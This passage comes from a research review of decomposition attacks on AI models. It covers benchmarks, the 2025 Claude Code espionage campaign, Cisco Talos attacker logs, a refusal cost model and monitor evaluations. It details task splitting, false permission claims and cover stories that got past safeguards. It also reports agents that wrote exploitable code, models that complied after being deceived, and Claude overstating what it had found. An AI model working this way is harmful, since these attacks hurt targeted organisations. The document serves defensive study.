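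Two of the agents in the table are open-weight models that an attacker could run privately, so their results are a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 32% of the split tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 53%, more than either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. An attacker with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 would have little reason to send the pieces of these tasks to either of those two models. DecompBench therefore provides strong evidence that agents don't recognise a harmful task once it is split, but much weaker evidence of uplift.

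### Coding agents and working exploits

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested a related kind of misuse. Companies often assign work to coding agents as tickets, each a short description of one change. The attacker is someone who can add tickets to the queue, such as a dishonest employee. The benchmark has 199 sequences of three routine-looking tickets whose changes create a security flaw only when combined.

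Nine coding agents from six companies worked through the sequences, starting a new session for each ticket. The share of sequences that ended in an exploitable flaw ranged from 53.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 85.9% for GPT-5.3, and the agents refused only twice in all the runs. When the researchers asked four of the agents outright for the same flaws, between 0% and 20.4% of attempts produced vulnerable code. Splitting the work got past two defences that appeared in these direct requests. The Claude models mostly refused, and the OpenAI models mostly wrote a secure version instead, which a count of refusals would miss.

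In a further test, the agents kept all three tickets in one session, and they usually still completed the work even though they had enough information to recognize the harm. If the separate sessions were what hid the harm, the success rate should have dropped to near the rate for outright requests. It fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4. By these figures, a shared session closed between 4% and 35% of the gap between split and outright requests, less than the half stated in the paper's summary.

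Agents assigned to look for problems did better than the coding agents. Ten reviewing setups checked the finished code as a colleague normally would, and on average they approved 24.8% of the exploitable results. Five reviewers told to think like an attacker approved between 3.0% and 17.6%. So in most cases the combined code contained enough evidence to reveal the flaw, and the coding agents missed it because nobody had asked them to look.

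The success rates cover only the candidate sequences that passed the researchers' checks, about half of the total. Steinberg and Gal warn that the figures do not measure how often ordinary tickets produce flaws.

### Made-up tasks and model graders

Most of these experiments use tasks that a model wrote, and several use a model to grade the results. In the flawed-code experiment, GPT-4 decided which attempts counted as successes. Combinations produced tidier code, so if GPT-4 favoured tidiness, part of the measured gain could come from the grading.

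Jones and colleagues reply that a grader's mistakes should affect single models and combinations about equally, and that the same weak model often wrote the final output in both conditions. Hiring security experts to grade all 12,000 outputs in the code experiment would have cost too much, and some of the researchers had trouble judging the code without a model's help. They did run one experiment without a model grader, in which an image generator that refuses to produce nudity drew a scene and a weaker one edited it to be explicit. The researchers labelled the shuffled images themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. On three sets of prompts, the combination succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, compared with 4%, 2% and 12% for the best single model.

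The later benchmarks mostly settle this objection. In DecompBench, fixed rules decide about three-quarters of the checks. A model decides the rest, and in a sample, its verdicts matched one researcher's labels 91% of the time. Steinberg and Gal ran the finished software and attacked it instead of using a model grader. Decomposition still worked in both, so the pattern isn't an artefact of grading, although the exact size of the 2024 gains remains uncertain.

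A more persistent problem is that the tasks are artificial. Jones and colleagues concede that their model-written tasks vary less than human ones would, but argue that the variety was sufficient, because scores on near-identical tasks would have bunched near 0% or 100%. Their outright requests also stated a malicious purpose, which invites refusal. Someone who asked for the same program without stating that purpose might have had more success, so the strong model's score of 0% may understate how well asking outright works.

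BSD's answer key is a weakness. A question stayed in the set if three strong models agreed on the answer, and that agreement is used as a stand-in for correctness, so an attacker who reached the same wrong answer as the models would count as a success. BSD also has only 50 questions, so each one is worth two percentage points. The large differences in the table can still be meaningful, but a gap of three or four points between two attacks means very little.

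### The attacker's own skill

A person who can break a dangerous project into the right pieces and put the answers back together may already know most of what the project requires. Such a person would get little uplift from the method, however well it scored in tests. Jones and colleagues accept that an attacker who could produce the harmful result unaided gains nothing from a second model, so their argument requires an attacker with some limitation. First, an attacker who wants to automate misuse has to fix one strategy in advance and can't give each case personal attention. Second, if models come to do work that no human can, no human attacker could produce the same results unaided. Their experiments mainly concern automation.

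Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that a weak model can stand in for an unskilled person. Qwen2.5-7B could only guess at the BSD questions, yet it split them well enough to get useful answers from GPT-5. Training it to split harmless questions improved its attacks but not its ability to answer by itself. In this test, splitting a question took less knowledge than answering it. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues similarly report that in their distributed attack, models too weak to solve a hard cybersecurity task could still coordinate stronger ones to solve it.

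This is good evidence against the claim that only an expert can find the pieces, but weaker evidence against the claim that only an expert can put them together. Qwen could see the answer options both when it split a question and when it chose an answer, so it never had to work out what a finished result would look like. A person working on a real project has no such list and has to notice when a piece is missing or wrong.

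The failures in DecompBench show how easily a mistake can go unnoticed. When GPT-5-mini failed through poor execution, the first mistake came in the last third of the subtasks 57% of the time. In one case the agent misread a reply, passed the wrong value to all the later steps and reported success throughout. The benchmark's checks found the error, but an attacker would have had to find it without them.

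The other tests assume the attacker starts with even more. GPT-4o split the DecompBench tasks using a description of the company's systems. Each ticket sequence in *MOSAIC-Bench* came with a worked solution and a program that demonstrated the attack, so its designer already understood the flaw. Splitting the task gives that attacker a way to get the flaw into a company's software, which matters a great deal, but it doesn't teach them anything new.

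None of these experiments measured what human novices can do. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, comes closer. It splits eight cyberattack tasks, chosen to be within a novice's reach, into harmless steps to test how useful code from mid-2025 models would be. Evidence from real attackers somewhat favours the sceptics. Talos, a security research group at Cisco, found that an attacker's existing ability largely determined what they got from AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Novices built projects that technically worked, but they lacked the expertise to improve them.

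The objection therefore bears more on who benefits from splitting a task than on whether anyone does. A complete novice may not notice that the assembled result is broken, and an expert needs little help. Splitting probably helps most those in between, who would recognise a working result but can't produce one hard part of it.

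## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have split real operations into tasks that each looked harmless. The best-documented example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. But in most of the known cyberattack cases, the attackers also lied about who they were or what they had permission to do, and the lie often seems to have helped them more than the splitting did.

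### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them (four, according to VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon*).

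The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to security tools that anyone can download. After a human operator entered a target, the framework broke the intrusion into small technical jobs, assigned them to separate instances of Claude, and used the results to choose the next jobs. These jobs included scanning a network for weak points, testing stolen credentials, and extracting data. According to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate in isolation.

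Based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's shorter announcement first gave the rate as thousands per second, but the company corrected this the next day.) People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking into it.

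In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the result. The operator's share of the time was at most about 14% (20 of 140 minutes), not counting the work people did to build the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building the framework the hardest part of the system. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

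### What the cover story added

Splitting alone did not get Claude to cooperate. The operators also said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic's full report calls this role-play "the key". The shorter announcement mentions the small tasks before the role-play and describes the combination as a jailbreak.

The full report's emphasis seems right. A network scan can pass as routine, but trying stolen passwords across a company's systems or ranking stolen files by their intelligence value would probably look suspicious even as a separate request. Such work is acceptable only with the owner's permission, which the attackers claimed to have in their cover story. Under Sun and colleagues' strict definition, every piece must be permissible when judged alone, so the campaign combined decomposition with deception.

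It is also unclear how much the splitting hid from Claude. Anthropic says that Claude carried out the pieces without access to the broader malicious context. But it also says that the framework used Claude to divide up the attacks, and that Claude kept track of operations over several days and wrote complete records of them, so at least some instances must have seen a large part of an intrusion. Splitting probably still made the story more believable, because Claude handled each target separately, and an instance working on one "client" had no sign that the same testers were also probing foreign governments.

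Besides concealment, a reason to split the work was to let the agents work in parallel. Programmers who use several agents at once divide up their projects in much the same way.

### How Anthropic noticed

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, gave this figure in testimony to Congress in December 2025, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The company runs several automated systems that look for suspicious activity, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which are patterns of the kind security analysts use to recognise malware. One of these systems triggered a human investigation.

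The full report attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack". This suggests that the group's accumulated activity exposed it more than the content of any one request did.

At first, Anthropic knew only that the activity was suspicious. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out what the group was doing across the separate sessions, who the targets were, and who was probably responsible. They used Claude to help analyse the enormous amount of data. They banned accounts as they identified them, so the group evidently had more than one. They also notified affected organisations and the authorities.

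At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham said that the attackers had used a private network to hide where their traffic came from, had broken the attack into components that "individually looked benign", and had deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged instantly. That rule would flag much of the computer security profession, whose job is to find weaknesses before attackers do.

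### Outside experts' doubts

Much of the criticism concerned missing evidence. Investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can check whether the same group attacked them, but Anthropic published none. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether they were among the victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. Private sharing doesn't let the public check Anthropic's account.

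Other experts doubted that Claude had worked so independently. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why attackers would get such reliable work from a model when other users get flattery, refusals and hallucinations. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the episode looked like "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Klein himself gave a similar description, telling CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic and that a person reviewed what Claude found before it went on to the next step.

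Ars Technica also asked whether the group would have broken into more organisations by conventional methods. Anthropic's report doesn't settle this question about uplift. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people, which measures the labour saved, but nobody outside the group knows how many of the thirty targets those ten people would have breached.

Some critics questioned the motives of Anthropic or the hackers. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could have built something in private, and she suspected that they wanted to be seen.

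These objections mostly do not dispute that the attackers split their work into smaller tasks. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought that Anthropic had probably overstated parts of the story, but he listed task decomposition among the details that "ring true". This claim is therefore among the least disputed in Anthropic's report, although the evidence for it still comes from Anthropic.

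### Comparing the campaign with 832 banned accounts

If splitting works, the pieces of a serious attack should look much like the pieces of a minor one. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) offer some evidence of this in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

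The espionage group received the maximum score, but the number of techniques it used did not set it apart. It used 30, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many and several low-risk actors used more. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out for how it used an AI agent to chain the techniques together.

This fits the idea that the danger of a split project comes from combining its parts. But the comparison is partly circular, because the score includes the attacker's threat profile and the actual or potential impact, and Anthropic already knew that this group had broken into important targets. The safer conclusion is that counting the techniques used would not have singled the group out.

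Most of the other accounts used Claude in more limited ways. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67.3% used it to write malware, while only 6.5% used it to move within a network they had already entered. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

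The study doesn't measure how many of these people split their tasks to hide their aims. About 80% of them used Claude Code, which suits work done in many small steps, so both attackers and ordinary programmers would normally send it a long series of narrow requests.

### Logs from attackers' own computers

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* provides evidence that doesn't come from an AI company. It analyses records of prompts from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

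Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way to get past the models' safeguards. It gave at least as much weight to simpler methods, although the headline of Mascellino's (2026) article in Infosecurity Magazine highlighted splitting. One of the most common simpler methods was to claim ownership of the equipment under attack. Many attackers also described their work as a hacking competition or as part of a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Talos reported that most of the time an attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied.

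Talos gives no counts for the different methods, so we can't tell how much more often attackers lied than split their work. But its examples suggest that many had little need for elaborate splitting. One person built a tool for flooding websites with traffic after telling the model that it was for testing defences on a home network. They made a long series of small requests, apparently because they didn't understand the code and could only ask for one change at a time. The model began to object as the true purpose became clearer, but it had already supplied the basic tool. The person appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could be used in an attack.

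In another case, a model objected to a bulk email project and called it "phishing-adjacent". It dropped the objection when the operator claimed, without proof, that the recipients were former users of the operator's own service. The model also invented an explanation for evidence against this claim. It already had the relevant facts, so seeing more of the project would not have been enough to prevent the mistake.

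Google Cloud also reported that a group it tracks as UNC2814 told Google's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor, and used this cover story to get help researching flaws in network equipment. Google did not describe the group splitting the work into harmless-looking requests.

The clearest case of deliberate splitting in the Talos report is Hephaestus, a set of tools for breaking into computer systems without human supervision. Its operators wrote 15 playbooks for different stages and divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos calls this division the core evasion technique and found little or no evidence that the models objected. The operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

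Even here, splitting the work served two purposes, hiding the campaign's intent and letting the agents run it unattended. The instructions are better evidence of an intent to hide. The operators replaced openly malicious wording with neutral terms, which doesn't make an agent better at its job but does make it less likely to refuse.

### When the purpose is unclear

Some of the logs that Talos recovered could belong to either a criminal or a security professional. One Portuguese-speaking operator used AI in 64 sessions to test Brazilian shopping and health care sites, among others. The operator called the work a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems) and supplied a report attributed to a security company. But the operator acknowledged that one address didn't belong to the target, and later had passwords tested against it. The model sometimes asked for written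 authorisation and sometimes accepted a brief claim that the site was the operator's own.

Another user had the model look for flaws at a company that ran a private bug bounty programme. The user's instructions listed which systems were in scope and which were off limits, and the model helped produce more than 40 documented findings. Talos judged this to be legitimate research.

The two users wanted similar kinds of help, and both worked through many small tasks, but only one had permission. The number and size of the tasks don't show that either user meant to hide anything.

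### Splitting as an ordinary way of working

The method used in the 2025 campaign has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyberattacks to illicit distillation, the bulk collection of a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic found the method in use among every class of cyber attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and noted that publicly available software now provides much of the necessary framework.

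In one operation, Chinese-speaking attackers, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. The attackers saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each new session could pick up where the last one had stopped. Attackers trying to hide the plan from Claude would have had good reason not to save this material. They more likely split the work for speed, though the individual agents may still have seen only their own part.

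A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations and tried to hide by using stolen API keys, which are credentials that let software use a customer's account. The attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' legitimate owners, which concealed who was making them and would have made the activity harder to assemble into one history. The attacker gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

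Propaganda provides better examples of harm built from ordinary tasks. A French advertising company used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. A legitimate editor might ask for many of these rewrites. Someone would notice the deception only by comparing the articles and seeing that one company controls all the sites.

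All of this work came from a single operator account, so the company had not spread its requests across accounts to avoid notice. It worked on one article at a time because that is how publishers work. Anthropic connected the sites partly through their shared web hosting, which no check of the requests themselves would have revealed. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little attention from real readers.

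A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude for both office work and propaganda. The operator ran a daily news operation through a local radio station and asked for scripts, employment contracts, job descriptions and a system for scoring staff. Some of these requests were not innocent, since the contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and the operator told Claude to put pro-Russian talking points into the news. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the staff scores, the operator kept the weighting under a neutral label. Claude did refuse to name real people as militants.

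Anthropic first identified this network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Most of the content looked like an ordinary local journalist's work, and only outside knowledge of the station and its backers showed what it was for.

Anthropic concludes from its cyber cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. This is hard to reconcile with Talos's finding that the result depends largely on the attacker's skill. The conclusions may differ because of how the cases were selected. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, while the Talos logs include many failures. For example, the Portuguese-speaking operator tried to log in to a site with about 1.9 million passwords, and none of them worked.

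### The cases nobody catches

Providers can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. The 832 accounts were also selected for having enough detail to classify. Nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed, so these reports can't show how common harmful use is or what share of it Anthropic's monitoring catches.

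This selection is a particular problem for evidence about splitting. The 2025 group made thousands of requests and attracted attention by keeping up the attack. A person who asked six ordinary questions over a month, from accounts that the provider couldn't link, might never be noticed. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent large, fast operations. The Talos logs don't depend on what providers detect, but they are biased too, because they come from attackers careless enough to expose their files.

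Attackers can also do part of a project where a provider can't see it. Talos saw one attacker switch to an uncensored model, which completed the work after the first model resisted. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google found hackers had installed open-source models on compromised cloud networks, where no commercial provider can monitor them. This would suit the division of labour that Jones and colleagues tested, because the strong model's provider would receive only the harmless requests.

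## What should a model do with a request that may be one piece of a larger harm?

In most fields, a model should answer such a request. Nearly everyone who sends one is innocent, and a single piece usually adds little to a harmful project. Refusal makes more sense when the finished project could do enormous damage, or when an attacker would struggle to get the piece elsewhere.

### One reply to many senders

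A shopkeeper and a thief may ask a model the same question about how people steal from shops. If the model has only the message to go on, it can't treat the two differently. Its reply is in effect a policy for everyone who sends that message, and the best policy is the one with the best results across all of them.

Suppose 10,000 people send a message and one of them is malicious. Refusing costs 9,999 people an answer. Let m be the malicious share of senders, h the harm that the answer adds in a malicious sender's hands, and b what an innocent sender loses from a refusal. Refusing does more good than answering only if

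m × h > (1 − m) × b

If one sender in 10,000 is malicious, refusing is justified only if h is more than 9,999 times b. Suppose the answer would save each innocent sender ten minutes. If the model refuses everyone, the innocent senders lose nearly 1,670 hours in total, so it should refuse only if the harm from answering would outweigh that loss.

Only the harm that answering adds counts here, as with uplift. If the answer raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 11%, h is one hundredth of the damage that a success would cause. Innocent people's losses from a refusal are counted the same way, so a student who is refused but finds the answer in a textbook loses only the time spent looking. Public availability therefore reduces both the harm from answering and the loss from refusing. It still tends to favour answering, because a determined attacker will probably search for longer than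 a curious student.

A stated reason makes it less likely that a requester is malicious only if honest people are more likely to give that reason than attackers are. Anyone can claim to own a shop, just as attackers in the Talos logs claimed to have permission. If thieves are as likely to make the claim as shopkeepers, the share of thieves is the same among people who make it as among everyone who sends the request.

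### How splitting changes the calculation

In the invented cases below, one unit of harm is one innocent person's loss, so b is 1. The first four rows concern a project that would do 30,000 units of harm.

| Request | Malicious senders | Harm added (h) | Refuse if h exceeds | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 99 | Refuse |
| One of six equal pieces | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,999 | Answer |
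| An essential piece | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9,999 | Refuse |
| An essential piece that attackers can get elsewhere four times in five | 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,999 | Answer |
| One piece of a catastrophic project | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,999 | Refuse |

Splitting the project into six equal pieces leaves each piece with a sixth of the harm. It also lowers the share of requesters who are malicious, because more innocent people want a piece than want the whole. The harm from the whole project is about 300 times the level that would justify refusing it, while the harm from one piece is about half the level that would justify refusing that piece.

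Answering all six pieces lets the attacker finish, but it may still be the right policy. If each piece has its own 9,999 innocent senders, they gain 59,994 units in total, while the attack does 30,000 units of damage. A model that can't tell the attacker from the others would then do more harm than good by refusing everyone.

Dividing the harm equally makes sense only if each piece helps a little by itself. Many projects fail without one essential part, so withholding that part prevents all the damage. But a model that treated every piece as essential would refuse all six, for a loss of 59,994 units, when a single refusal with a loss of 9,999 would have stopped the project. Ideally, a model would refuse only a piece that attackers can't easily replace and that few innocent people want. A provider that studies a field in advance may be able to identify such a piece, but a model that sees only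 one request usually can't.

Nobody can measure these quantities well. If the malicious share is one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the harm needed to justify refusal rises tenfold, and for very rare crimes the share is little more than a guess. Some people also reject the comparison and would refuse more often, because they don't think any number of lost minutes can outweigh a death. But refusals can also lead to deaths, for example when a doctor goes without an answer.

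### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That standard is hard to apply to a split task, because a model can seldom foresee from one piece what the combined answers could do.

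Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI kept its red lines, including never allowing its models to help create biological or nuclear weapons. A new provision tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating work or acting indirectly. This could stop a model from dividing a forbidden task among other agents, but it concerns the model's own conduct, and in decomposition the user usually divides the task. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

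The previous edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said that when a user's purpose was unclear and no other rule forbade the answer, the model should normally assume good intentions and comply. It should never ask about the purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. This makes sense because asking would force the honest majority to explain themselves, while an attacker could lie.

One of the 2025 examples concerns the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should calculate the volume for someone who merely asks, but refuse someone who says they plan to build the bomb. Refusing hardly slows anyone down, because the formula is taught in school. OpenAI's reason for refusing was that helping after such a statement would implicitly endorse the plan, which is separate from the balance of harm and benefit. The rule does little against decomposition, because a person asking for one piece need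 not mention the project.

In another example, the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, without detailed instructions. OpenAI accepted that a thief could misuse the second answer, but classed this as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", for which it could act against the user's account. For dual-use information in general, OpenAI told models to give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the risk. It allowed no exception for educational or historical purposes.

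The 2025 edition also let models translate or reformat dangerous text that a user supplied, because this adds little risk when the user already has it. But it barred them from filling in missing parts, which makes it harder for an attacker to use a strong model to complete a harmful document.

OpenAI did not expect the model to prevent every kind of misuse, and the model was not supposed to enforce the law. Some violations depend on how people use an answer afterwards, and OpenAI said it deals with these mainly at the system level. Its automated monitoring looks for violations, and after human review the company may refer cases of imminent, serious physical danger to law enforcement.

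*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company wants Claude to be helpful to the people it works with and to society, while avoiding unsafe or unethical actions. It adds that humanity doesn't need to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, but must avoid irrecoverable mistakes. For split requests, these aims would support answering ordinary questions freely and taking more care with pieces of a project that could do irreversible damage.

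Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would make OpenAI the judge of moral questions on a very broad scale. For split requests, this approach means OpenAI weighs more of the considerations in advance and gives the model a rule. A rule makes the model's behaviour easier for researchers and other users to predict, but a model with more room for judgement may respond better to a suspicious combination of requests that no rule covers.

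### Refuse, answer or say less

The main drawback of caution is over-refusal, or refusing requests the model should have answered. This drawback can be small on average. Anthropic's 2026 filters refused only 0.05% of real traffic, and some of those refusals were presumably correct.

But a filter with a low overall refusal rate can still refuse a large share of one profession's requests. Suppose one request in 5,000 comes from researchers in a sensitive branch of biology. Refusing all of their requests would make the model useless to them but add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

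Even a low rate of wrongful refusals also adds up over long tasks. Innocent people split their work too, and an agent may need 50 answers to finish a job. If wrongful refusals occurred at random 0.05% of the time, about 2.5% of these jobs would include at least one, compared with about 40% at a rate of 1%.

One position is that models should refuse more in the most dangerous fields despite these drawbacks. The case is strongest where a successful attack could kill a great many people. A piece that adds a million units of harm is worth refusing even if only one sender in a million is malicious. These refusals burden biologists who study dangerous organisms to prevent disease, and students, who usually have less proof of a legitimate purpose than an established laboratory does. Falling back to a less capable model, as Fable 5 does, reduces the burden, and a provider can also give vetted researchers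 fuller access.

The same policy would be harder to justify in cybersecurity, where defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, so refusing can also lead to harm. If answering helps cause one attack but lets one of the 9,999 innocent senders prevent another that is equally serious, the two effects cancel out, and any benefit to the other 9,998 is a reason to answer.

A second position is that the model should answer and leave detection to the provider, which is close to OpenAI's 2025 approach to doubtful intent. This avoids most refusals of researchers, students and defenders. But closing an account does not take back the answers its user already has. Late detection still helps against an operation that needs the model every day, as the 2025 espionage campaign did, because a ban interrupts it. It helps much less against someone who needs only a few answers and gets them all before being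 detected.

Whether a model should compromise by answering in less detail depends on how much of the harm lies in the detail. Suppose a full answer brings 9,999 units of benefit but adds 15,000 units of harm, so the model shouldn't give it. A general answer that keeps 60% of the benefit and 20% of the harm brings about 6,000 units of benefit and adds 3,000 of harm, which is better than refusing. If it also keeps 60% of the harm, it adds 9,000 units, and refusing is better. The evidence on which case is more realistic is mixed. In the leakage tests, attackers worked out forbidden facts from ordinary knowledge, but in DecompBench a single wrong value could ruin a whole project.

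Students often want to understand how something works, so a general answer may be enough for them. A researcher repeating an experiment or a defender repairing a flaw usually needs the details, and a vague answer that looks complete could be worse for them than a refusal. OpenAI's value of honesty and transparency includes being truthful about what the model does, so a model that follows it should tell the user when it has left something out.

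### What a model can know about other conversations

A model has only the text it receives, which may not include the whole conversation. The 2025 Model Spec explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts part of it, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant messages. The first piece of a split task may therefore be missing when the last one arrives.

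The model has even less information when developers connect their own software to it. As OpenAI notes, they can send any sequence of messages, including replies the model never wrote. The apparent history may therefore be incomplete or invented. The model also cannot determine whether there is a separate end user, or what that person does with its output.

Memory between conversations can greatly change when a model should refuse. For the message with one malicious sender in 10,000, suppose the attacker has already asked for the other five pieces, and so has one in a thousand of the innocent senders. About ten innocent people and one attacker then share that history, so the malicious share is one in 11. Refusing them makes sense if the piece adds more than ten units of harm, compared with 9,999 without memory. The model can refuse those 11 people and still answer the other 9,989.

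This works only if the memory contains the earlier pieces and the model recognises how they fit together. Steinberg and Gal's coding agents usually completed the harmful sequence even with all three tickets in one session, so access to the history may not be enough.

The 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a person's intentions. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that a model shouldn't use remembered material merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the material is out of date or that the model has misread it. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and a suspicion that six old questions belong to one project is an inference. These rules protect innocent people with unusual histories,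 but they may make a model slower to act on a real pattern of misuse.

Cornelißen adds that a model should answer questions about its use of context completely and accurately. A model that refused a request because of earlier conversations would have to say so if the user asked. This could let an innocent user correct the misunderstanding, but it would also show an attacker what had aroused suspicion.

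Users can also leave ChatGPT's memory off. The model may then receive the sixth piece without the first five, though a separate monitor might still be able to compare all six.

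## What can be detected when the requests come from one account?

When all the requests in a split project come from one account, a monitor that reads them together can catch many projects that checking each request separately would miss. But current monitors often act before anything harmful has happened, and they stop a sizeable share of innocent people who ask about the same subjects. Providers therefore also review whole accounts afterward, sometimes with human investigators.

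### Rereading the conversation

The simplest stateful monitor rereads the conversation whenever a message arrives and judges the requests together. Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). To build their dataset, DecomposedHarm, they split harmful tasks for AI agents into innocent-looking subtasks and had people check the results. They found that mixing in random innocent subtasks made the harm harder to recognise.

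In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared monitors on the agent part of the dataset, which has 582 harmful sequences and 583 innocent ones. The harmful sequences contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The sequences contain only the user's messages, so a Gemma 4 model wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools.

The main measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots a monitor's recall against its false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a random harmful conversation a higher suspicion score than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table also gives recall at a false positive rate of at most 10%. The last column gives the share of harmful conversations in which the first flag came at the right time, between the agent's first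 harmful commitment and the action that completed the task.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations that another model call picked out | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
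| User and tool messages, with one of Chen and colleagues' prompts | 0.958 | 95% | 26% |

The monitor in the first row never reads the history but still catches 78% of the harmful conversations. Most of these tasks must therefore include at least one step that looks bad by itself, so they are not clean decompositions by the strict definition. Reading the history adds about 17 percentage points of recall, which is a fairer estimate of what memory contributes here than the 96%.

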